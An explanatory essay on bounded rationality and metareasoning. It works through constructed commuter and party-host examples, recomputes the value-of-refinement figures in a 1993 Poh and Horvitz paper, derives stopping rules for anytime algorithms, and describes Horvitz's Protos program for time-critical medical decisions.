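# Choosing a simplified decision model when time is short

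## What it means to choose a decision model under time pressure

A decision model is a formal description of the actions open to an agent, the events the agent is unsure about, and the value of each outcome. Physicians, engineers and planning programs use such models to decide what to do. A detailed model tends to lead to better decisions than a rough one, but it takes longer to solve, and waiting can make the outcome worse when a patient is deteriorating or a train is about to leave. An agent in a hurry therefore has to choose which model to solve before it can choose an action. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied the choice of model since the 1950s, mostly under the names bounded rationality (rational choice by agents with limited time and computing power) and metareasoning (reasoning about which computation to do, with which model, and for how long).

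### A small decision as a model

In this constructed example, a commuter has to catch a train at 8:25 and can reach the station by bus or bicycle. The chance of rain on the way is one half. Traffic is heavy on 40 per cent of wet mornings and 20 per cent of dry ones, and in heavy traffic the bus arrives too late. The bicycle always arrives in time. Catching the train is worth 100 points to the commuter and missing it is worth 0. A dry bicycle ride subtracts 10 points and a wet one subtracts 60.

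Points of this kind are utilities, numbers that express how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, write for a choice c with possible outcomes o as

EU(c) = Σ P(o | c) × U(o)

The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent makes that choice. The bus catches the train on 60 per cent of wet mornings and 80 per cent of dry ones, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70. The bicycle's is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65, so under this model the agent should take the bus.

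An influence diagram shows the same model as a graph. It has one node for the decision, one each for rain and traffic, and one for utility. An arrow runs from rain to traffic, because rain makes heavy traffic more likely, and arrows run into utility from the other three nodes. An arrow into the decision node instead marks something the agent will know when choosing. If the commuter learns from a reliable forecast, before leaving, whether it will rain, the diagram gains an arrow from rain to the decision, and the solution becomes a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Here the best policy is to take the bus in rain and the bicycle otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 75.

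Other decisions come in steps. At each stop, the commuter on the bus can stay on or get off and walk. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes such a problem by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards along the way. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. With ten stops, three levels of traffic and twenty-five possible values for the minutes left, the bus ride has 10 × 3 × 25 = 750 states, and a policy must specify an action for each.

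### Three ways to simplify

An abstraction is a simplified decision model made by merging, omitting or coarsening parts of a more detailed one. Its appeal is a shorter solve time, the time a particular algorithm needs to compute a recommendation from the model. One standard algorithm for the bus ride starts at 8:25 and works backwards, computing the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The amount of computation grows with the number of states.

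Merging treats several states as one. If the model combines medium and heavy traffic into "slow", 750 states become 500. The policy must then assign the same action to both, so if the commuter should walk in heavy traffic but stay on in medium traffic, it will be wrong in one of the two.

Leaving out traffic cuts the number of states to 250. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so dropping ten of them can shrink a model about a thousandfold. Coarsening time so that the model allows a decision only every five minutes leaves 150 states. But if the bus reaches a stop at 8:12, the plan then can't include getting off there, even if that is the only way to make the train.

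None of these savings is certain. A bus can reach several different stops in five minutes, so a longer time step gives each state more successors. Removing a variable that influences two others can leave those two directly dependent on each other, which may make the smaller graph harder to solve than its size suggests.

How someone drops a variable also matters. Suppose the commuter has no forecast and leaves rain out by assuming a dry morning. The bicycle then appears to be worth 90 and the bus 80, so the model recommends the bicycle instead of the bus. If the commuter instead averages over wet and dry rides beforehand, the bicycle keeps its correct value of 65 and the smaller model still recommends the bus. The averaged model fails only when a forecast is available, because it cannot recommend one action for wet mornings and another for dry ones.

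The harm from a flipped recommendation is usually measured by decision quality, which is the expected utility of the chosen action in the real problem or in a reference model, the most detailed model available. The model that assumes a dry morning predicts 90 points, but the bicycle it recommends has a decision quality of 65, 5 points below the bus. Predictive accuracy is a poor substitute for decision quality, because a model can predict the wrong score and still lead to the right choice. Suppose the commuter has the forecast and deletes only the arrow from rain to traffic, assuming heavy traffic on 30 per cent of all mornings. The model then predicts 80 points when the true value is 75, but it recommends the right policy.

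*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 workshop paper by Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, that went online in 2013, describes several of these options for medical programs. It starts from the fact that exact probability calculations in densely connected networks are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm avoids explosive running times in the worst case. A program could rank the arrows in a network by importance and include only the most important ones at first. It could also store several networks at different levels of abstraction and switch to more abstract ones as time runs short. Horvitz classed both methods as heuristics, whose performance is uncertain, and left open how much they reduce decision quality.

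### Deadlines and delay

Time pressure comes in two forms that call for different behaviour. Under a hard deadline, an answer keeps its full value until the deadline and is worthless afterwards. If the commuter can still make the train by leaving within five minutes, and nothing else is at stake, it doesn't matter that a model takes four minutes, but the same model is useless if only three minutes remain.

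When delay causes a steady loss, each unit of time before the agent acts reduces utility, but the answer never loses its value abruptly. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) uses the case of a patient who suffers a constant loss for as long as a clinician puts off treatment. The loss can also be multiplicative. In the 1987 paper, Horvitz multiplied the value of an answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes, so delay removes the most value where the answer is worth most. Real situations also combine gradual loss with a deadline, and often the agent does not know exactly when the deadline is.

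### The value of computation

The value of computation is the expected gain in decision quality from a computation, minus the cost of the time it takes. For a choice between a detailed and a simplified model, with a steady cost of delay c, it is

VOC = (Q_detailed − Q_simple) − c × (t_detailed − t_simple)

where Q is decision quality and t is solve time. A positive result favours the detailed model.

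Suppose the commuter without a forecast needs one minute to solve the model that assumes a dry morning and four minutes to solve the full model (the numbers are again constructed). The full model improves decision quality by 70 − 65 = 5 points but takes three minutes longer. If each extra minute loses the commuter 1 point, because it shortens a coffee at the station, the value of using the full model is 5 − 3 = 2, and the commuter should use it. If each extra minute loses 2 points, the value is 5 − 6 = −1, and it is better to solve the simple model and take the bicycle, even though the bicycle is the wrong choice under the full model. The two models are equally good when each extra minute loses 5/3 of a point.

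The commuter cannot know that the gain is 5 without solving the full model, and by then it is too late to decide whether to solve it. In practice, the commuter estimates the gain from similar cases. If the full model has overturned the simple one's advice on two mornings in five, and gained 10 points each time, the expected gain is 4. The commuter would then solve the full model at 1 point a minute (4 − 3 = 1) and skip it at 2 points a minute (4 − 6 = −2).

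The commuter might also solve the simple model first and then the full one. That takes five minutes in all but gives the commuter an answer after one. This is a crude anytime algorithm, meaning one that the agent can stop at any moment with a usable answer, and whose answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Horvitz and Breese, who prefer the word "flexible", also require that the answer never get worse with time, that a small cut in time reduce quality only a little, and that the answer approach the ideal one given enough time. The commuter's procedure fails the second requirement because its quality jumps from 65 to 70 at the fifth minute.

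An algorithm's performance profile is a record or prediction of how its answer improves with running time. An agent can use profiles to compare methods before running them, and the best choice depends on how quickly delay reduces an answer's value. Horvitz illustrated this in 1987 with a patient in intensive care whose treatment depends on the probability of some condition. Random simulation on the full model gives a better estimate in the long run, but a strategy that leaves out parts of the model improves faster at first. Simulation has the higher peak value while the patient is fairly stable. If the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, delay reduces value faster, and the simplified model has the higher peak. The curves behind the example are sketches, not measurements, but they show that neither method is better in every situation.

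*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) follows the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computations in the sequence. The formula for two models is a special case of this definition. Callaway and colleagues imagine an emergency manager who runs slow simulations of a tornado to decide which cities to evacuate. One simulation may be too noisy to rule out an evacuation, so it seems worthless on its own, but two together might be enough. A manager who values each simulation as if it were the last will therefore stop too early. For the same reason, an agent that considers one small refinement of a model at a time may wrongly conclude that adding detail is never worthwhile.

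### From Simon to Russell and Wefald

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) objected that the standard account of rational choice requires computations that nobody has seen people perform. He described simplifications that a chooser "may deliberately introduce" into its model so that it can do the necessary computations. One is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first action that leads to a satisfactory one, a strategy Simon named satisficing. In chess, this means looking for positions that are clearly won. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game allow roughly 10^24 legal continuations, but found that a search of this kind had to examine fewer than a hundred in two test positions.

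Satisficing has an advantage over the formula above because it needs no explicit estimate of the loss from thinking longer. However, it gives no guidance on how good an action must be to accept it when time is short. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes two ways to build a model that can be solved in practice: find the best action in a simplified world, or find a good enough action in a richer one. Choosing an abstraction and solving it exactly is the first way.

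The statistician Leonard Savage held that people have to frame decisions in "small worlds", which Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, explains as abstractions of the key elements of a problem. Savage also saw that expected utility theory leaves out the cost of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* relates his example of a bet on a remote digit of π. A bettor who followed the theory strictly would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to add the cost of thinking to the theory would end in paradox. Another statistician, I. J. Good, still tried to account for it. He distinguished type I rationality, which maximises expected utility and ignores the cost of deliberation, from type II, which takes that cost into account.

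Type II rationality sets an aim but doesn't specify how a machine could pursue it. Horvitz and others began to supply methods in the late 1980s. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman defined the expected value of computation and used it to control how much computation a medical program does before it acts. Russell and Wefald (1991) turned the idea into a step-by-step rule in which, as Schut and Wooldridge describe it, the agent compares the expected value of deliberating further with that of acting now at every moment, and does whichever is worth more. Russell later applied the standard to whole programs instead of single computations, under the name bounded optimality.

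### The regress problem

Choosing a model also takes time. If the commuter spends two minutes working out whether the full model is worth three extra minutes, those two minutes belong in the calculation, as does any time spent deciding whether to work it out at all. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) illustrates this difficulty in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* with a decision about retirement savings. The first problem, D0, is how much to save. But people deliberate before they invest, so a fuller description, D1, includes the available ways of deliberating among the options. They can also deliberate about which of those ways to use, which gives D2. The argument for each step applies equally to the next, so it is unclear which problem the saver faces and whether any action counts as the rational one.

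Some theorists have tried to solve the whole hierarchy at once by proving that it converges to a limit. Thorstad doubts that this helps, because each level is harder to solve than the one below and soon adds little benefit, and because an infinite series of problems does not resemble the situation of someone with limited time. The objection seems right for an agent in a hurry, since a theory of how to use scarce thinking time should not require unlimited thinking time.

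Builders of working systems choose where to stop the regress of reasoning about reasoning. Horvitz concedes in a footnote to his 1987 paper that without some imposed limit on higher-level reasoning, the analysis would never end. Horvitz and Breese keep the top level so simple that it takes a small, constant time, which they include in the total. In one of their numerical examples, it takes a hundredth of a second, against about nine seconds for the computation it controls. The top level can be this fast only if it uses a shortcut, because finding the best sequence of computations exactly is intractable, as Callaway and colleagues point out. The shortcut usually consists of work done beforehand, such as profiles from earlier runs or a formula with its constants already filled in. This avoids the regress when the decision is made, but the new case may differ from the ones behind the estimates.

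## The party-location problem and the value of refining a model

The commuter choosing between bus and bicycle had two finished models to pick from, but often the detailed model doesn't exist yet, and someone has to spend time improving the simple one. That person must decide whether an improvement is worth making before knowing what it will reveal. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, a 1993 paper by Poh and Horvitz that went online in 2013, shows how to estimate the value of each possible improvement in advance. Its running example is a host deciding whether to hold a party indoors or outdoors. Several of the paper's numerical results are wrong, and correcting them changes which improvement the host should make first.

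### Earlier work on the value of modelling

By the 1970s, decision analysts, who build decision models for companies and governments, were asking what their work was worth. *The Economics of Decision Making*, a Stanford doctoral thesis (Rice 1974), treated the design of an analysis as itself a decision problem. Rice regarded assessing a probability or running a computation as an experiment whose value is that of the information it produces. Rice credited James Matheson of the Stanford Research Institute with the idea that an analysis exists to supply data for the primary decision.

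Watson and Brown took up the question in *The Valuation of Decision Analysis* (1978). Brown (1978) summarised two methods from that work in *Research on Decision-Analytic Technology*. The first assumes that a person's options have a correct ranking, the one they would reach after "infinite and impeccable analytic pains". It values an analysis by how much it should reduce the loss from departing from that ranking. The second compares expected utility with and without the analysis. It requires fewer judgements, though Brown acknowledged that they may be harder to specify.

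Nickerson and Boyd (1980), in *The Use and Value of Models in Decision Analysis*, defined the expected value of modelling as the increase in the expected value of the outcome from using the model's results. They found that, under certain conditions, this value is highest when all the options look equally good beforehand. Poh and Horvitz added a common formula for different kinds of improvement to a model, so that an analyst or a program could compare them and decide which to make next.

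### The host's model and five ways to refine it

The host thinks the chance of rain is 0.4. The utilities run from 0, for an outdoor party in the rain, to 1, for an outdoor party in the sun. An indoor party is worth 0.67 if it rains and 0.57 if it is sunny. The expected utilities are

outdoors: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

indoors: 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.61

so the model favours staying indoors, but only just.

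Poh and Horvitz sort improvements into three groups. Quantitative refinement improves the model's probabilities or utilities but keeps its structure. Conceptual refinement changes the categories. The host might split "rain" into "drizzle" and "downpour", or add an action, such as holding the party on the porch. Structural refinement adds or removes a variable on which another one depends, such as wind speed, which may affect the chance of rain.

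Splitting a state reverses the merging described earlier, and it matters in real problems too. For example, health economists must decide whether a model of coronary artery disease should have one disease state or separate states for high and low risk. *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling* cites models of breast cancer and of varicella vaccination in which the choice of structure changed the recommendation.

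### The expected value of refinement

Let μ_k be the expected utility that action k will have in the refined model. Before refining, the host does not know μ_k but can say how likely its different values are. A host who refines the model will see all the μ's and choose the largest. On average, that yields E[max μ_k]. A host who does not refine has to choose one action now, and the best choice is the one with the highest average, which yields max E[μ_k]. The difference is the expected value of refinement:

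EVR = E[max μ_k] − max E[μ_k]

EVR cannot be negative. In every possible refined model, the best action is at least as good as the one the host would have chosen anyway, so it is also at least as good on average. EVR is zero if the host's original choice remains best in every refined model, so refinement is valuable only if it might change the decision.

The second term uses averages over the possible results of further thought. Poh and Horvitz call these averages operative values, an idea they take from *A Perspective on Modeling in Decision Analysis* (Tani, 1978). That paper argues that analysts with limited budgets have to approximate and therefore misstate their own uncertainty.

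### Better probabilities and better utilities

Suppose first that the host could think harder about the chance of rain, π. The host expects to settle on a value between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. An outdoor party is worth 1 − π and an indoor one 0.57 + 0.1π, so the two are equal at π = 0.43/1.1, or about 0.391.

Above that threshold, the host stays indoors and the extra thought gains nothing. Below it, the host moves the party outside and gains 0.43 − 1.1π. The gain is 0.10 at π = 0.3 and falls steadily to zero at the threshold, for an average of 0.05. The chance of ending up below the threshold is about 0.455, so

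EVR = 0.455 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0227

Poh and Horvitz give 0.0224, because they use 0.38 as the threshold.

Two constructed variations illustrate Nickerson and Boyd's result. If the host's range were still 0.2 wide but centred on 0.391, where the two locations look equally good, the refinement would be worth 0.0275. If the range ran from 0.4 to 0.6, the refinement would be worth nothing, because staying indoors would be the better choice at every point in the range.

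Now suppose the host keeps the chance of rain at 0.4 and thinks harder about the utilities instead. The two outdoor outcomes define the ends of the scale, so only the indoor ones are uncertain. The host expects to put an indoor party between 0.62 and 0.72 if it rains and between 0.52 and 0.62 if it is sunny. The expected utility of staying indoors then lies between 0.56 and 0.66, against exactly 0.60 for going outside. The host would switch only if the indoor figure came out below 0.60. That has a chance of one in three, and the average gain when it happens is 0.0133:

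EVR = 1/3 × 0.0133 ≈ 0.0044

The paper's figure of 0.0273 is about six times too high. For indoor utilities between 0.60 and 0.61, the calculation uses the formula for the wrong side of the probability curve, so the probabilities add up to 1.04.

### Splitting "rain" and adding the porch

The host splits "rain", which has a probability of 0.4, into a downpour and a drizzle with a probability of 0.2 each. An outdoor party in a downpour is still worth 0, but in a drizzle it might be worth between 0.05 and 0.15. Indoors, the host expects a utility between 0.67 and 0.77 in a downpour and between 0.57 and 0.67 in a drizzle. At the midpoints of these ranges, going outside is worth 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.62 and staying indoors is still worth 0.61.

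The default plan has now flipped to outdoors. Settling the utilities exactly would place the outdoor party somewhere between 0.61 and 0.63 and the indoor one between 0.59 and 0.63. The chance that indoors comes out ahead is one in six, and its average lead in those cases is 0.005:

EVR = 1/6 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0008

Poh and Horvitz give the value of refining the model as 0.3008. This is impossible, because neither action can be worth more than 0.63 and the default is already worth 0.62, so the gain cannot exceed 0.01. Even a perfect weather forecast would be worth only 0.248 in this model. The paper reports the integral as 0.9208 instead of 0.6208, so subtracting 0.62 gives 0.3008 instead of 0.0008.

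The value of splitting "rain" depends on which plan is the starting point. In the original model, every kind of rain made an outdoor party worth 0. Noticing that a drizzle is less bad raises the value of the best plan from 0.61 to 0.62, even before the host settles any utility exactly. EVR leaves out that gain because the default plan already uses the provisional utilities. Measured from the original plan of staying indoors, the split is worth about 0.0108.

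The porch enters as a third action in the model with both kinds of rain. The host is sure it is worth 0.81 in the sun but can only place it between 0.17 and 0.27 in a downpour and between 0.37 and 0.47 in a drizzle. Its average expected utility is 0.614, just below the 0.62 of going outside. Each rain utility could move by 0.05 in either direction and has a probability of 0.2, so the porch's expected utility could be anywhere between 0.594 and 0.634. It beats 0.62 with a chance of about 0.245, by an average of 0.0047:

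EVR = 0.245 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.0011

The paper's answer of 0.0057 follows correctly from its probability curve, but that curve runs from 0.564 to 0.664, a range two and a half times as wide as the stated utilities allow.

| Refinement | Plan without it | Value in the paper | Recomputed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better probability of rain | Indoors, 0.61 | 0.0224 | 0.0227 |
| Better utilities for indoors | Indoors, 0.61 | 0.0273 | 0.0044 |
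| Splitting "rain" | Outdoors, 0.62 | 0.3008 | 0.0008 |
| Adding the porch | Outdoors, 0.62 | 0.0057 | 0.0011 |

Improving the probability of rain is the most valuable of the four refinements, though the paper's figures rank it third. Splitting "rain" is the least valuable, but a host who trusted those figures would do it first. The advantage of improving the probability does not depend on the different starting points. In a constructed check, improving it over the same range is still worth about 0.0215 in the model with both kinds of rain, if rain remains equally divided between them. Improving the probability is also worth more than the 0.0108 gained by splitting "rain" from the original plan. The slips do not affect the formula for EVR, but they matter in an example about ranking refinements.

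### New conditioning variables

Poh and Horvitz give a formula for structural refinement but no numbers for the party, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a windy day and a calm day are equally likely, and the chance of rain is 0.6 on a windy day and 0.2 on a calm one. If the host must choose the location before knowing the wind, the overall chance of rain is still 0.4, and adding wind to the model changes nothing. Adding it could help only if thinking about wind led the host to revise that 0.4.

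If the host can feel the wind before choosing, the model gains an arrow from wind to the decision. The host then stays indoors on a windy day, which is worth 0.63, and goes outside on a calm one, which is worth 0.80. The average is 0.715, which is 0.105 better than the original plan. Poh and Horvitz treat this gain, the value of information, as a special form of structural refinement. In related work they proved that no structural refinement can be worth more than perfect information. For the host's original model, that limit is 0.258, the gain from knowing for certain whether it will rain.

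An agent can sometimes compare the value of information about different variables without using numbers. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, a later paper by Poh and Horvitz, ranks variables by their position in the influence diagram. If wind affects the party only through rain, perfect information about rain is worth at least as much as perfect information about wind, whatever the probabilities and utilities. An agent can read this ranking off the diagram quickly, but the ranking is partial and doesn't show whether either piece of information is worth obtaining.

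### Subtracting the cost of refinement

A refinement takes time to make, and the larger model may take longer to solve. Poh and Horvitz therefore define the net expected value of refinement as

NEVR = EVR − C_a(t_a) − C_c(Δt_c)

where t_a is the time the assessment takes, Δt_c is the added solve time, and C_a and C_c convert those times into losses. This is the value of computation from the previous section with the work of building the model included. When a consultant works with a client, assessment usually takes so much longer than solving that the last term hardly matters. It can matter a great deal for a program that assembles large models by itself.

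Suppose, in another constructed case, that each refinement takes the host ten minutes and each minute subtracts 0.001 from its value. Refining the probability of rain then has a net value of 0.0227 − 0.01 = 0.0127, and the other three refinements are not worth making. A host who followed the paper's figures would start by splitting "rain", for a net loss of about 0.009.

Every refinement changes the value of the later ones, so finding the best sequence would require a search through all of them. Poh and Horvitz propose a greedy procedure instead:

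1. Set a fixed amount of effort for each available refinement.
2. Compute the net value of each one, assuming that the agent will act straight after it.
3. Make the refinement with the highest net value and return to the first step with the new model.
4. When no refinement has a positive net value, solve the model and act.

Poh, Fehling and Horvitz (1994), in *Dynamic Construction and Refinement of Utility-Based Categorization Models*, applied the same kind of control to models that sort things into categories. The agent repeatedly chooses between improving the model further and acting immediately. An improvement can make a concept more abstract or more detailed.

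The assumption in the second step is "typically invalid", as Poh and Horvitz admit, because the agent usually can refine again. It leads to the mistake that Callaway and colleagues described with their tornado simulations. Suppose the porch has an expected utility of 0.56, and assessing its utility in a downpour could shift this by up to 0.05 in either direction, as could assessing its utility in a drizzle. Neither assessment alone could lift the porch above 0.61, so neither could displace the outdoor party at 0.62, and each has an EVR of zero. Together they could lift it to 0.66, and if all the values in both ranges are equally likely, the pair is worth about 0.0011. A greedy host would never discover this, even if the assessments took no time or effort. Poh and Horvitz suggest looking two steps ahead when every single step has a negative net value, which would catch this pair but miss three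 assessments that are valuable only together.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations start from a range for something the host has not worked out yet. Poh and Horvitz acknowledge that the method's value "hinges on the availability" of such probabilities. They suspect that experienced analysts know roughly what a given kind of refinement tends to reveal, and that their estimates would be fairly stable for familiar types of problem. An automated system could instead collect statistics on how past refinements turned out. They test neither suggestion in the 1993 paper.

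The reply is more convincing for routine decisions than for new ones. A hospital program that builds similar models every day could collect a useful record, but a host planning a first garden party has no such record. The regress problem also returns, because the formula for net value leaves out the time it takes to make the estimates. After splitting "rain", the host has to give a range for each of three utilities, which may take nearly as long as settling them. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* similarly notes that, for health models, building the model and its probability distributions may be harder than the calculation that follows.

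Rice had already simplified the analyst's task for cases where the value of a decision is a quadratic function of the choices and the unknowns, and the unknowns are independent. In those cases, the analyst only needs to judge how far an assessment is likely to shift the mean of each unknown, not the rest of its distribution. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, also rely on judgement, but about how far the output of each part of a model may be from the truth. They then compute what it would be worth to learn those errors, and interpret the result loosely as an upper bound on the value of improving the model. If that bound is less than the cost of further work, the analyst can stop.

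Statistics on past modelling reduce that reliance. Brown's 1978 report describes an early attempt to value three completed decision analyses with hindsight, hoping to predict the value of similar ones. Hobbs, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Better Transmission Planning Models*, did this more systematically for the electricity grid of western North America, using hypothetical inputs. They built eight versions of a planning model by switching three features on or off: a more realistic network, limits on how quickly generators can start and change output, and 48 sample hours instead of 24. They then used the most detailed version as the reference model to cost the transmission lines each version recommended.

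On average, the more realistic network saved $3.2 billion, the extra hours $1.6 billion and the generator limits $0.3 billion. The simplest version achieved more than 90 per cent of the roughly $48 billion benefit of building new lines. Adding the realistic network to the simplest version made it take about 125 times as long to solve, whereas adding the extra hours tripled the solve time. A planner short of time would therefore do well to add the hours first.

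The effect of the generator limits was less predictable. Adding them to the simplest version led to a plan that cost $1.9 billion more, but adding them once the network was realistic saved about $2 billion. EVR can't be negative because it is calculated as if the agent's own probabilities were correct, but a refinement can still lead to a worse decision when measured in the reference model. A greedy planner with accurate records of the simplest version would reject the generator limits at the first step, even though they become valuable later.

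Hobbs and colleagues also compared plans based on one future with plans based on five possible futures for fuel prices, demand and policy. Including all five was worth about $3 billion and made the simplest version of the model take about 14 times as long to solve. *Value of model enhancements*, a journal article on the same grid, found that this was the most valuable of the four improvements, worth up to 14 per cent of the total benefit of the lines built in the first ten years. The most detailed version in the 2016 study took about 4,600 times as long to solve as the simplest. Because measuring the value of a refinement this way requires solving the refined model, the results come too late for the decision under study, but they can supply the probabilities for the next similar decision.

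## Stopping a computation when delay is costly

The host uses a greedy procedure to decide when to stop improving a model. A similar decision comes up while a computer is solving a finished model, because a rough answer now may be worth more than a better one later. In a case taken from Horvitz's 1987 paper, a clinician waits for a result that an anytime algorithm keeps refining, while the patient's harm from delay grows at a constant rate. Horvitz and Breese worked out the best moment to stop in this case. Their solution is a short formula, but it assumes that the agent knows in advance how quickly the result improves. Much of the later research on stopping concerns agents that don't know this.

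### The stopping rule

Suppose that decision quality after t seconds of computation is 1 − exp(−kt). It starts at 0, the value of acting with no computation, and approaches 1, the value of a complete answer. The constant k measures how fast the algorithm works. With k = 0.1, each second closes nearly a tenth of the remaining gap. If delay costs c per second, the net value of computing for t seconds is

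V(t) = 1 − exp(−kt) − ct

A further moment of computation adds quality at the rate k × exp(−kt), which is highest at the start and falls steadily. The agent should continue while this rate is above c and stop when the two are equal:

k × exp(−kt*) = c, so t* = −ln(c/k) / k

Horvitz and Breese consider an algorithm with k = 0.1 and a patient who loses c = 0.04 per second. Then c/k = 0.4, the logarithm of 0.4 is −0.916, and the agent should stop after 9.16 seconds. By then quality has reached 0.60 and delay has removed 0.37, for a net value of 0.23. If the case is twice as urgent, so that c = 0.08, the agent should stop after 2.23 seconds. By then quality has reached 0.20 and delay has removed 0.18, for a net value of 0.02.

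The agent always stops at a quality of 1 − c/k, which shrinks to zero as c approaches k. Once c reaches k, computing is not worthwhile, because even at the start, when quality rises fastest, the gain is no greater than the loss from delay. In this example, the limit is c = 0.1 per second. It drops to about 0.096 if the agent also needs a hundredth of a second to work out the stopping time, because near the limit the loss from that extra delay exceeds the gain from the computation.

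A slower algorithm should sometimes be stopped sooner. If k were 0.05 instead of 0.1, with c still at 0.04, the best stopping time would fall from 9.16 to 4.46 seconds, because the algorithm's rate of progress would drop below the cost of delay sooner.

The same rule can be used to choose between models. In his doctoral thesis, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) proposes finding the best stopping time for each available method, then running the method with the highest net value. In this constructed example, a detailed model has the quality curve 1 − exp(−0.1t). A simplified model approaches its limit five times as fast, but the limit is only 0.6, so its curve is 0.6 × (1 − exp(−0.5t)).

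| Cost of delay per second | Detailed model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67 after 23.0 s | 0.51 after 6.8 s |
| 0.04 | 0.23 after 9.2 s | 0.36 after 4.0 s |
| 0.10 | 0 (act at once) | 0.18 after 2.2 s |

The detailed and simplified models are equally good when delay costs about 0.023 per second. The agent should solve the detailed model when delay costs less than that, and the simplified one when it costs more.

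The formula depends on the shape of the curve. If progress slows down and later speeds up, the net value can have several peaks, and the agent has to compare them. When the deadline is uncertain, Horvitz's thesis first finds the best stopping time as if there were no deadline, then accounts for the chance that the deadline will cut the computation short before then.

### Dividing time between planning and running

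An agent can also spend time making a computation faster before running it, for example by reformulating the problem. The second question in Horvitz and Breese's report is how to divide the available time between this planning and the computation itself. Let t_m be the planning time, t_e the running time and K(t_m) the speed that planning achieves. For this problem they mostly use a different quality curve, which gives a net value of

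V = 1 − 1 / (K(t_m)^b × t_e^a) − c × (t_m + t_e + t_mm)

The exponents a and b express how strongly quality responds to running time and to speed, and t_mm is the time the agent needs to solve this equation. The curve is negative for very short runs, so it is meaningful only after the first moments.

At the best division, one more moment of planning is worth exactly as much as one more moment of running, and both are worth c. It follows that t_e = (a/b) × K/K′, where K′ is the rate at which planning raises the speed. If planning raises the speed in a straight line from k₀, so that K = k₀ + l × t_m, and a and b are both 1, the solution is

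t_m = ((l²/c)^(1/3) − k₀) / l and t_e = k₀/l + t_m

In a constructed example with k₀ = 2 and l = 1, an agent facing a cost of 0.008 per second should plan for 3 seconds and run for 5, for a net value of 0.896 before subtracting the cost of t_mm. Without planning, its best option is to run for 7.9 seconds, for a net value of 0.874. As the situation becomes more urgent, the agent should drop planning first. Planning time falls to half a second at a cost of 0.064 per second and to zero at 0.125, where a two-second run is still worthwhile.

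Sometimes the agent needs an answer of a fixed quality f as soon as possible. With the earlier exponential curve, the running time is −ln(1 − f)/K, and the total of planning and running time is shortest when K² = −l × ln(1 − f). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that f = 0.95 and that k₀ and l are both 0.1. Running the algorithm immediately would take 30 seconds, but planning for 4.5 seconds and then running it for 5.5 would take 10. Horvitz and Breese's printed formula for planning time in this case contains a slip and agrees with their own condition only when l = 1.

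The regress stops here because t_mm is a constant. It lowers the net value by c × t_mm but doesn't affect the best t_m and t_e, so the agent doesn't have to decide how long to think about dividing its time. Horvitz argues in his thesis that people who worry about regress often assume that reasoning about a computation is at least as hard as the computation itself. The formula is a counterexample to that assumption, provided that a, b, k₀ and l suit the problem.

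### Protos

Horvitz built a program called Protos to control computation in medical decisions. After each step, Protos re-evaluates whether to continue, rather than fixing a stopping time at the start. A user gives it two possible conditions, two treatments, the utilities of the four outcomes and how fast each utility falls with delay. An emergency physician helped set all of these inputs. The probabilities come from a belief network, which is an influence diagram without decisions or utilities.

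In one case from the thesis, a patient suddenly has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause is either left-ventricular failure (a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber) or hypovolemia (a dangerous loss of blood volume). The treatments conflict because hypovolemia requires extra fluid and heart failure requires removing it.

| Treatment | Patient has hypovolemia | Patient has heart failure |
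|---|---|---|
| For hypovolemia | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| For heart failure | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With these utilities, treating for heart failure is better only if the probability of heart failure is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.24. In the thesis's model, the benefit of treating heart failure declines quickly with delay, so this threshold rises while the program computes.

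Protos estimates the probability with an algorithm called bounded conditioning. It splits the network into many simpler ones and solves the most influential first, which yields an upper and a lower bound that move closer together. In tests that *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* reports for a 37-variable intensive-care network, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. After each simpler network, Protos does the following:

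1. It treats all probabilities between the two bounds as equally likely and finds the best treatment at the midpoint.
2. It uses the expected narrowing of the bounds to estimate how much better the choice would be after another step.
3. It subtracts the cost of the delay, including the small amount of time the estimate takes.
4. It continues if the result is positive and otherwise recommends the current best treatment.

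If both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold, no further computation can change the choice, so the program stops. For the same reason, the expected value of refinement is zero when the host's plan cannot change.

In the first version of the heart case, Protos stopped after 9 seconds, having solved one of 108 simpler networks, and recommended treating for hypovolemia. A complete calculation would have taken 865 seconds and led to the same treatment. Calculated with the exact probability, the value of that recommendation was 0.72 after 9 seconds and would have been 0.66 after 865 seconds.

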